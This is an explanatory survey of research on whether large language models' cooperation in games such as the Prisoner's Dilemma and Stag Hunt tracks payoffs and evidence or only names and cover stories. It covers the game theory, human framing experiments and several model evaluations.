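# Do language models' strategic choices track decision-relevant evidence or only labels?

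## Labels, evidence and what a game requires of a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists use it to analyse auctions, price wars and wage bargaining, and psychologists use small games in the laboratory to find out when people cooperate. Researchers have recently given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their interest is partly practical, since companies now use these models as agents that buy, bid and negotiate for someone else.

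A language model receives a game as text that gives the rules and payoffs, along with names, a setting and a tone. Some of that wording has no bearing on which move is best. A model may work out the best move from the payoffs and the other player's likely behaviour, or it may pick whatever move usually goes with words like "friend" or "Wall Street". A single answer will often look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires a clear account of what the right move in a game depends on.

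### Two games

A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for every player in every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and experimenters usually give it as money or points. In both games below, two players each choose once, at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

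The Prisoner's Dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stag Hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player cooperates, the row player gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so the row player can decide without predicting what the other will do. Game theorists call defecting a dominant action here, meaning that it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Both players have the same reason to defect,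 so they end up with 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

The Stag Hunt has no dominant action, because the best move is to do whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 6 and defecting yields 4. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and there is a third in which both players randomise. The concept therefore gives a single answer in the first game but not in the second, where two perfectly rational players could settle on 6 each or on 2 each.

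What closes the gap is belief, meaning a probability distribution over whatever a player cannot see. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the Stag Hunt the expected payoffs are

- cooperate: 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p*
- defect: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Cooperation is better when 1 + 5*p* > 2 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 3*p* for cooperating and 2 + 4*p* for defecting, so defection is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive at every *p*.

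A player's beliefs about what others will do often depend on beliefs about their types. A type is a set of hidden characteristics, such as the lowest price a seller will accept. Suppose some people always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell which people are which. A player who puts the chance of meeting a cooperator at 1/4 expects a payoff of 2.25 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, and so should defect. If the player puts the chance at 1/2, the expected payoffs are 3.5 and 3, and the player should cooperate.

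### Evidence and labels

Evidence here means information that changes which action is best for the player. Payoffs, private signals and an opponent's record can all be evidence. A label is a name, tag or description that could change without changing which action is best. A cover story is the narrative used to present a game, such as a business meeting or a talk between friends.

Whether a fact counts as evidence depends on the game. If a player learns that the opponent cooperated in eight of ten earlier Stag Hunts, and takes that record as a fair guide, then *p* is 0.8, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 3.6. If the opponent had cooperated in only two of ten, cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 2.4, so the record determines which choice is better. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same record doesn't affect which choice is better for a player who wants only a high payoff.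 It can matter if the payoffs change. For example, if the lone defector's payoff is cut from 6 to 3, cooperation is better whenever *p* is above 1/2.

Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent if they have the same actions and the same payoffs once the names are matched up. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, state this formally. A framing *f* of a game replaces each action *a* of player *i* with a renamed action ℓ*ᵢ*(*a*), one for one, and it is payoff-equivalent when, for every pair of actions,

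*uᵢᶠ*(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *uᵢ*(*a*₁, *a*₂)

where *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff in the original game and *uᵢᶠ* the payoff in the reworded one. Writing "A" for "cooperate" and "B" for "defect" meets the condition, and so does a story about two shopkeepers setting prices, provided that its numbers land in the same cells. The condition covers actions and payoffs only. Two descriptions can satisfy it and still lead a reader to expect different behaviour from the other player.

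No version of a game is free of associations. Ockenfels and Schier (2020), in *Games as frames*, found that whether a game's incentives are aligned or opposed is itself a contextual cue that affects how people approach social interaction, and they conclude that no game description is neutral. An experimenter can therefore compare a bare matrix with other descriptions of the game, but cannot treat it as an unlabelled baseline.

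### Invariance and sensitivity

If a player follows evidence and ignores labels, its choices should stay the same when only the labels change (invariance) and move in the right direction when the evidence changes (sensitivity).

Invariance by itself proves very little. A player who defects in every game without reading it is perfectly invariant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this is also the choice game theory recommends. The fault appears only when the experimenter switches to the Stag Hunt with a cooperative opponent, where the player still defects and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 6. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, who turn invariance into a robustness score, make the same point about real models. They reanalysed an experiment that Lorè and Heydari published in 2024 and found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by then, was the steadiest of three models across two cover stories because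 it cooperated fairly seldom under both.

Sensitivity alone is also misleading when labels and evidence change together. Suppose one Stag Hunt prompt describes "a trusted partner who cooperated eight times in ten" and another "a ruthless rival who cooperated twice in ten". Cooperating with the partner and defecting against the rival fits the records, but a player who read only the adjectives could make the same choices. To separate the two explanations, the experiment also needs a ruthless rival with the good record and a trusted partner with the bad one. Even clear sensitivity in one format may not carry over to another, since a model can handle a plain payoff matrix well and then play differently when the same numbers appear in a story.

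### When following a label is a mistake

Failing the invariance half of the test is an error only if the payoffs describe everything the player cares about, the label carries no information about how others will act, and the player's goal is the same under both descriptions. Experiments with people show that each of these conditions can fail.

Labels often carry information about what other players are likely to choose. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people who need to coordinate without talking can do so by choosing an option that stands out, which game theorists now call a focal point. In the standard example, two people must find each other in New York without having agreed on a meeting place. Grand Central Station is a good choice because the other person is likely to think of it too, and only that shared expectation makes it a better place to meet than others.

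Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, extend the idea to the name of a whole game. They describe two Stag Hunts with identical payoffs, one called "let's get 7" and the other "let's get 9". In both, coordinating on the risky action pays 9 each and coordinating on the safe one pays 7 each. Players could reasonably settle on the safe action under the first name and the risky one under the second. To have that effect, the second name must make each player confident that the other will take the risky action, since a player who takes it gets nothing if the other plays safe, and the risk is worth taking only when *p*, the probability that the other also takes it, is above 7/8.

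The threshold of 1/3 in the Stag Hunt above is much easier to cross. Suppose a player who sees the game without a title thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p* = 1/4. Defecting is then the better move, by 2.5 to 2.25. If the experimenter announces a "Community Game" to both players, the first player might expect the title to make the other more inclined to cooperate and raise *p* to 1/2. Cooperating is then worth 3.5 and defecting 3. The payoffs are the same, but the title has changed the best action from defecting to cooperating, so strictly speaking it has become evidence.

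The same reasoning fails in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If the title again raises *p* from 1/4 to 1/2, the advantage of defecting over cooperating grows from 1.25 to 1.5. A title that makes the other player more likely to cooperate therefore strengthens the case for defection, and no title can make cooperation the better choice for a player who only wants the highest payoff.

Yet people do cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a friendly name. In the best-known demonstration, *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American college students played seven rounds of the game, which was called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", and Israeli trainee pilots did the same with Hebrew equivalents. Both groups cooperated more under the community name, and *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that it made the Americans more than twice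 as likely to cooperate. The name had far more influence than outsiders predicted, while players' reputations for being cooperative did not help predict who would cooperate.

Playing seven rounds makes the result harder to interpret, because even a selfish player may gain by cooperating early if the other is likely to return the favour. In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) removed that possibility by having participants play only once, for money, under the name "Community Game" or "Stock Market Game". They called the actions A and B so that words like "cooperate" would not add associations. The text of the study is also a chapter of co-author Mollerstrom's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013), which reports that 26.4% of players cooperated under the stock market name and 44.9% under the community name.

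In two further treatments in the same experiment, a computer picked the other person's action, at the rates at which people had chosen it in the ordinary game, and the other person did not know what the game was. The effect of the name almost disappeared, with 26.8% cooperating under one name and 28.7% under the other. If "community" simply made people want to be kind, it should have done so here too, because a real person still received the money. The team then had the players move in turn, so the second mover could respond to the first player's action instead of guessing it. First and second movers each cooperated at about the same rate under both names. The team concluded that the names affect cooperation by changing players' beliefs about each other, not their preferences.

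That conclusion is plausible, but the two formats were not tested under the same conditions. The games with moves in turn took place in 2009, two to three years after the simultaneous ones, and used students from only one of the two original institutions. The original effect there was borderline, with cooperation at 20.7% and 34.6% (p = 0.052). The authors call for a single study comparing both formats directly. Later research is mixed. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg and colleagues, 2020) reports the pattern its title describes. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other has no say, so there is no action by the other to predict. But *Investigating Dishonesty* cites an experiment in which presenting a dictator game as a question of taxes did change what people gave. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*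 finds that preferences and beliefs both predict how much people contribute to a common pot.

Defection is dominant in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a belief about the other player should still matter only if people care about more than their own money. Mollerstrom separates the game form, which is the table of material payoffs, from the game, which is the table of what the players actually value. Suppose a player values the other's points as much as their own, except when they are behind. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is then worth 4 + 4 = 8 to this player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 6 + 1 = 7. Mutual defection is worth 2 + 2 = 4, and cooperating against a defector, which leaves the player behind, is worth 1. These values turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice whenever *p*, the believed probability that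 the other player cooperates, is above 3/4. A name that raises *p* above 3/4 therefore gives such a player a good reason to cooperate.

If the player had valued the other's points in every case, cooperating against a defector would be worth 7. Cooperation would then be dominant, and the name would again be irrelevant.

People may also care about what others expect of them. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a dictator who has $1,000 to divide and feels guilty about giving less than the recipient expects. The dictator gives half when the game is called the "let's split a grand game", but small change is enough when it is called the "German tipping game". The recipient has no move under either name, but the name changes what the dictator thinks the recipient expects, which is part of what the dictator cares about.

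A name's meaning also depends on who reads it. In an experiment at the University of Bonn with 255 participants, Dufwenberg and colleagues asked groups of three to contribute to a shared project and called the task either "the experiment" or "the community experiment". The community wording lowered both contributions and what people thought others expected of them. The paper offers no firm explanation beyond a possible difference between groups of participants. So experimenters cannot assume that "community" signals cooperation even to people, and they have less reason to assume that it leads a language model to expect a cooperative opponent.

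The premise that the goal stays constant is most clearly false when the game's description tells players what to aim for. In a 1958 experiment that Mollerstrom recounts, Morton Deutsch told one group of players to consider themselves partners with an interest in each other's welfare, and told another that their only motivation should be to win as much money as they could. The two groups behaved differently, but this was not a failure of reasoning, because they had different goals.

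This problem is more serious with language models, because a model receives its description of the world and its instructions through the same prompt, and it has no use for points unless the prompt gives it one. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare two cover stories, a conversation between friends "aiming for compromise" and a meeting of chief executives. If a model cooperates with the friends, we can't tell from the choice alone whether the word "friend" swayed it or it took compromise as its assignment.

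In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) ran into a related difficulty. They had a model write short scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and varied whether the two parties were allies, enemies or neutral. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%; Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did so 54% and 40% of the time. "Ally" is informative about how the other side will act. That would not justify the difference if defection were dominant in each scenario, but the researchers deliberately kept the payoff numbers out of the text. The scenarios mention frustration, reputation and a strained partnership, so a reader could fairly think that betraying an ally has worse consequences than betraying an enemy. In that case, the label has changed the payoffs. The result shows that the models' choices depend on the relationship, but it is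 weak evidence that they reason badly about games.

An experimenter can meet most of these objections by showing the full payoffs in the prompt under every description and stating the goal in the same words each time, for example to earn as many points as possible for oneself. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, if the model understands the task and its choice still changes with the name, the change is a mistake, whatever the model believes about the other player. In the Stag Hunt, the name could properly affect that belief, so the experimenter also needs to hold the belief fixed. The economist Ernst Fehr suggested that Ellingsen and colleagues do this in their own experiment by telling players how often people had in fact cooperated. If *p* is fixed this way at, say, 0.8 under both names, cooperation is the right answer under both, and a different belief about the other player cannot justify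 defecting when the title mentions Wall Street.

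## The same payoffs told as different stories

The best-known early experiment on cover stories with language models kept the payoffs the same but changed both the story and the goal, so its most striking result is hard to interpret. Later experiments have controlled more of the prompt, and the story still matters in them, but usually less.

### Chief executives and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, all since superseded. They combined each of four games with each of five cover stories: a meeting of two chief executives, a summit between two countries, a negotiation between industry leaders over environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a decision facing two friends. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times, choosing once per run and answering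 with a single letter. A peer-reviewed version followed as *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024).

Every prompt listed the payoffs in full and called the actions only "C" (cooperate) and "D" (defect). The table gives the points a player earns in each outcome. The last column follows from those points, where *p* is again the probability that the other player cooperates.

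| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the player defects | Both defect | Cooperating pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | never |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | *p* is below 1/6 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | *p* is above 1/6 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | always |

In Snowdrift (or Chicken), each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, rather than by matching the other as in the Stag Hunt. In Prisoner's Delight (or Harmony), cooperation is dominant.

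Lorè and Heydari published their results as charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read approximate counts off those charts for two of the stories. These are the numbers of cooperative choices out of 300, first with chief executives and then with friends:

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 26 → 97 | 0 → 296 | 10 → 274 |
| Snowdrift | 39 → 102 | 0 → 297 | 42 → 279 |
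| Stag Hunt | 50 → 101 | 245 → 299 | 170 → 300 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 57 → 130 | 300 → 300 | 258 → 300 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated as a chief executive and almost always cooperated as a friend. It might have predicted more cooperation from a friend than from a rival executive, but in this game defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does.

Snowdrift is an even better test of that explanation. Cooperating there is worth 3 + 2*p* and defecting is worth 2 + 8*p*, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate should defect. GPT-4's switch from 0 to about 297 would make sense in terms of points only if it thought a friend was less likely to cooperate than a chief executive, so greater trust in friends doesn't explain the result.

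The change of story may also have changed the model's goal. In the business prompt, the model had to choose the strategy that would "accrue the largest profit" to its firm. In the prompt about friends, it had to choose whatever would be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit its personal values, as measured by a subjective score in points. The payoff text that followed was the same in both cases and set the highest possible score as the goal. Read literally, the points already include the value of the friendship, and defecting still earns more of them. But a reader could easily take the friendship as the real goal and the points as secondary.

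GPT-4 gave that reading when Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a cooperative choice. It wrote that even if it ended up with fewer points, "the value placed on our friendship would carry weight beyond ...". The explanation comes from an informal follow-up, so it shows that GPT-4 could read the prompt this way, not that it did so in all 296 runs. Still, the result that looks most like a reasoning failure could be the model doing what the prompt asked.

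The Prisoner's Delight results are less open to this objection. Cooperation is both the dominant action and the friendlier choice, so a profit-seeking executive and a loyal friend should both cooperate, and their different goals can't justify different cooperation rates. GPT-4 cooperated in all 600 runs, but LLaMa-2 cooperated about 258 times as an executive and 300 times as a friend, and GPT-3.5 about 57 and 130 times.

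GPT-3.5 also defected in most runs under both stories, which suggests that it had trouble with the game itself. When asked to explain one of these choices, it listed the payoffs correctly but then wrote that 2 points was higher than 3.

The executives, the summit and the competing colleagues are all stories in which the player's goal is simply its own side's gain. LLaMa-2 still defected significantly more often as an executive than in the other two stories in every game except the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lorè and Heydari note that some of the differences between stories are small in absolute terms. Most of the large change in behavior in this experiment came from the story about friends, which also changed the stated goal, and a smaller effect remained when the goals were similar.

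### Putting a number on robustness

*Same Game, Different Story*, the paper by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, turns comparisons like these into a score between 0 and 1. If *P* and *Q* are the model's shares of cooperative and defecting choices under two stories, and *M* is the average of the two, the score is

*R* = 1 − ½[*D*(*P*, *M*) + *D*(*Q*, *M*)]

Here *D*(*P*, *M*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. To calculate it, one takes *P*(*a*) × log₂(*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)) for each action *a* and adds up the results. The average of the two divergences is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. (The paper uses natural logarithms and divides by log 2, which comes to the same thing.)

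For GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the calculation is:

- with chief executives, *P* is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting
- with friends, *Q* is 0.987 and 0.013
- the average, *M*, is 0.493 and 0.507
- *D*(*P*, *M*) = log₂(1/0.507) ≈ 0.98
- *D*(*Q*, *M*) = 0.987 × log₂(0.987/0.493) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013/0.507) ≈ 0.92
- *R* ≈ 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

GPT-3.5 scores about 0.93 in the same game, even though its cooperation nearly quadrupled, from 26 runs to 97. It looks robust because it mostly defected under both stories, and the formula penalizes moderate changes only lightly. A shift of 24 percentage points lowers GPT-3.5's score by only 0.07, while GPT-4's shift of 99 points lowers its score by 0.95.

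Lorè and Heydari had described GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context, which seems to contradict its high score, but they measured sensitivity differently. They fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices and checked how much worse the predictions became without information about the game or about the story. GPT-3.5 played the four games so similarly that even a modest effect of the story outweighed the effect of the game. For GPT-4, the game mattered more than the story, and LLaMa-2 fell in between.

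*Same Game, Different Story* reports an average robustness of 0.783 and a rise in cooperation of 30.7 percentage points with friends. These effects are smaller than the counts imply because the paper shrinks every effect by 30% to test whether its conclusion would still hold. Without the shrinkage, the figures would be about 0.69 and 43.8 points. The 30% is an arbitrary safety margin, not an estimate of the error in reading the charts. The paper is dated 2026 but contains no new model runs, so its evidence is about models from 2023.

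### Stories written by language models

Five stories is a small sample, and any one of them may have quirks. Robinson and Burden, whose results on allies and enemies appeared above, dealt with this by having Llama 3.3 70B write 6,000 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, 100 for each of the 60 combinations of ten topics, three relationships and two settings (the real world or an imaginary one). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then read every story twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

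The topic strongly affected how often the models cooperated. Llama cooperated in 26% of the stories about sport and 75% of those about 21st-century global politics. Claude's rate ranged from 38% for American business to 74% for 21st-century politics, and GPT-4o's from 43% to 71%. Moving from the real world to an imaginary one barely changed the averages, but it had large effects in particular cases. With allies in fifth-century politics, for example, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in real settings and 37% in imaginary ones.

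Some of the variation came from the order of the two options. Swapping them changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. Much of the rest was predictable from the type of story. A classifier given only the topic, relationship, setting and option order predicted Llama's choice correctly 74% of the time, and one given a numerical summary of the whole text was correct 82% of the time. Choices varied just as much among stories that the models explicitly identified as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

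The design's weakness is that the payoffs may not have stayed the same across stories, which were supposed to leave out payoff numbers and did not convey the payoffs consistently in words. One of Robinson and Burden's sample stories gives the numbers anyway, as "happiness" levels for Apple and Google. In another, a Roman emperor and a Persian king choose between building up their armies and investing in their economies. Both empires get "moderate growth" whether both arm or both invest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has to be better than mutual defection, so this story describes a different game. Some of the differences between topics may therefore reflect the payoffs described in the stories.

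In *GT-HARMBENCH* (February 2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues checked the games more closely. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 high-stakes stories with numerical payoffs, based on a catalogue of AI risks, and discarded stories that did not clearly match the intended game. In 99.7% of the final set, the payoffs were in the right order for that game. Two people classified 30 of the stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed with each other on 26.

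In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma from the set, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival country faces the same choice. In the story, the minister gets the best outcome if only their own country speeds up, and the worst if only the rival does. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

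The researchers presented games as stories, as the same stories with numerical payoffs added, and as payoffs alone. They scored each answer by whether it fitted a Nash equilibrium and whether it led to the highest total payoff for the two players, assuming that the model was playing a copy of itself. These standards conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defection is the equilibrium but mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. When given only the story, the models reached mutual cooperation in an average of 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

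Adding payoff numbers to the stories raised equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models, and lowered socially best play by 10.6 points. Socially best play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. When shown only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models played the equilibrium 91% of the time on average, and most defected nearly every time.

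Cobben and colleagues suggest that explicit payoffs make models reason in a more self-interested way. That fits the data but doesn't show which answer was the mistake. An arms race affects civilians who are not in a payoff table for two governments. A model that limits the weapons in the story may be taking those civilians into account, while the table alone gives it only the two players to consider. Adding numbers to the full story is a fairer comparison because the civilians are still there, though a model could reasonably take the numbers as a statement of what counts. The results show that a model's behaviour on bare payoff tables is a poor predictor of its behaviour in realistic stories, which matters for anyone who tests models on abstract games. They are weaker evidence that the models reason badly.

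### Keeping the goal the same

Most of these experiments are open to the objection that a story changes what the model should value. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) prove that a model perfectly aligned with its user must choose the same way under every payoff-equivalent story. They explicitly assume that the user's values depend only on the payoffs and that there is a single best way to choose. If the user cares about being kind to a friend, the first assumption fails and the proof does not apply.

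For their experiment, they wrote 40 alternative stories for each of seven tasks, mostly with the help of ChatGPT, and drew the payoff numbers at random. To measure the effect of the stories, they fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoff numbers in some of the stories. They then applied it to a new story and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that story. The result is a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means the two formulas work equally well by any standard.

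The average distance across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models was 0.35. It was lower for a choice between two lotteries (0.05) and games shown as payoff tables (about 0.20). It was higher for contributions to a common pool (0.46), offers that the other side could reject (0.48), gifts (0.53), and money sent to a partner who might return some of it (0.53).

The distance was largest where the right answer depends most on the player's values. No calculation determines how much money a model should give away, so the stories could reasonably affect its answer. For example, in the game where the other player can reject an offer, the standard version describes that player as an anonymous participant, while the alternative stories describe "a collaborator who was also involved in the work". Most people would think the collaborator deserved more.

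Part of the pattern may come from the measurement, because the lottery and table games offered only two choices while the others allowed a range of amounts. But this can't explain all of it, since a number-guessing game also allowed a range of answers and its distance was only about 0.20.

Asking the models to reason step by step also affected the games differently. It cut the distance by 80% in the payoff-table games, where DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, chose an action that belonged to a Nash equilibrium 99.5% of the time. But it increased the distance by 21% when models made offers that the other side could reject. Dong and colleagues suggest that writing out reasons helps a model find the payoffs in mathematical problems but can also give it more opportunity to focus on the fairness of a particular story.

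In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) addressed the objection more directly by giving models the same goal in every version of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. One version used standard game theory language. A moralised version described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person "for personal gain", and a third described the actions in terms of risk. In all three, the model was given the same payoffs and instructed to maximise its total, and its assigned role included an instruction to focus on its long-term payoff. Each model played a copy of itself in 30 runs per version.

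The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 19.3 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 9.0-point difference was not significant. These effects are far smaller than the 99-point difference in GPT-4's cooperation between the executives and friends versions. But the models, games and wording also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reduction came from holding the goal constant.

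The versions also differed in ways that could mislead a careful reader. The risk version called cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier", although a defector was certain to earn at least 1 point in a round and a cooperator could earn 0. Because the game was repeated, one different choice early on could also lead to different replies in later rounds.

In the same study, Ye and colleagues rewrote the short description of the model's role from ordinary sentences into a bulleted list with almost the same words. This had a much larger effect, though it could hardly have altered anyone's values. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Changes in the format of this description moved Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by as much as 77.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 36.0, but DeepSeek-V3.2's by only 7.7. The goal in every format was to maximise the long-term payoff. If a model's cooperation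 depends this heavily on layout, a difference in cooperation between two cover stories may partly reflect incidental differences in formatting.

Changing the story affects some models less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a common pool as a "community project initiative" with the same rules. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original and 94.0% in the retelling. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of free riders fell substantially, from 69.3% to 45.7%. The paper treats the behaviour as largely unchanged because o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama, but this shows only that the ranking of the two models stayed the same.

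The models in all these story experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may choose more consistently, at least when they reason before answering. *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 and three frontier models on 12 variants of a prompt for matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When the prizes favoured one action, the models' choices differed detectably between variants in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

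This is only indirect evidence about cover stories, because the 12 variants may differ less than a business meeting and a talk between friends do. Choosing consistently also doesn't mean playing well here. In 65 of 72 versions of the prompt for one role, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 40 replies, and an opponent who knew this could beat it every time.

A cover story usually changes several things, including the names of the actions, and those names can matter more than the story itself. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated even under a neutral description of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and stopped doing so only when the experimenters replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

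## Renamed actions and changed payoffs

If a model cooperates less when the actions are no longer called "cooperate" and "defect", it was relying at least partly on those names. That doesn't tell us whether it would respond to a change in the payoffs. To find out, an experimenter has to change the names and the payoffs separately. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) does this with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors.

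The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment combined two sets of action names ("cooperate" and "defect", or "stag" and "hare") with the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt payoff tables shown at the start. The prompt listed every payoff and included an instruction for the model to maximise its points. Each game lasted 16 rounds, and the model received the full history before each choice.

The models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 played both with and without extended thinking. The models were prompted to give a move directly, reason step by step, or consider several perspectives. Some runs also took a majority vote over repeated answers. Each model played copies of itself and four simple programs. One program played the equilibrium of a single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma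 means always defecting, and another repeated a fixed cycle of moves. A third played the best reply to the model's most frequent move, and the fourth played the best reply to its latest move.

The paper's appendix seems to have swapped two sets of table headings. Two players who always cooperate earn 4 points a round under Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, or 64 in total. Yet the tables headed as a change of names alone show fully cooperative pairs earning 96, which is possible only with Stag Hunt payoffs. Sorted by their payoffs, the tables give these shares of cooperative choices for models playing copies of themselves with the direct prompt:

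| Model | Dilemma, usual names | Dilemma, new names | Stag Hunt, usual names | Stag Hunt, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both modes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
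| Mistral Large | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each figure averages only five games, and the less consistent models varied a lot from game to game, so a gap of 0.3 may be chance. Renaming the actions alone made little difference to most models. Mistral Large was the least steady, and its average score against a copy of itself fell from 61.4 to 52.6.

Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama cooperated with their copies in every round of both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Their totals rose from 64 to 96 only because mutual cooperation was worth more points in the Stag Hunt. Georgousis and colleagues take these perfect Stag Hunt scores as evidence of real sensitivity to incentives. Cooperating with a cooperative partner is reasonable in both repeated games, but a model that did so without considering the payoffs would have got the same scores. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking gives better evidence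 of sensitivity, since it never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated in 60% of rounds in the Stag Hunt.

The program with the fixed cycle provides a fairer test because it alternates between defecting and cooperating whatever the payoffs are. Over 16 rounds, a player can earn:

- by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 × 6 + 8 × 2 = 64
- by always defecting in the Stag Hunt, 8 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 48
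- by always cooperating in the Stag Hunt, 8 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 56
- by matching the program's move each time in the Stag Hunt, 8 × 6 + 8 × 2 = 64

The best possible score is 64 in both games. With the direct prompt and the usual names, DeepSeek R1 averaged 62.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 47.8 in the Stag Hunt, where it still defected about 90% of the time. When only the names changed, it scored 62.2. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking fell from 63.4 to 48.8 when the payoffs changed. In the Stag Hunt with the usual names, no model averaged more than 54.0 over five games under any prompt, which is less than a player would score by cooperating every time without noticing the pattern.

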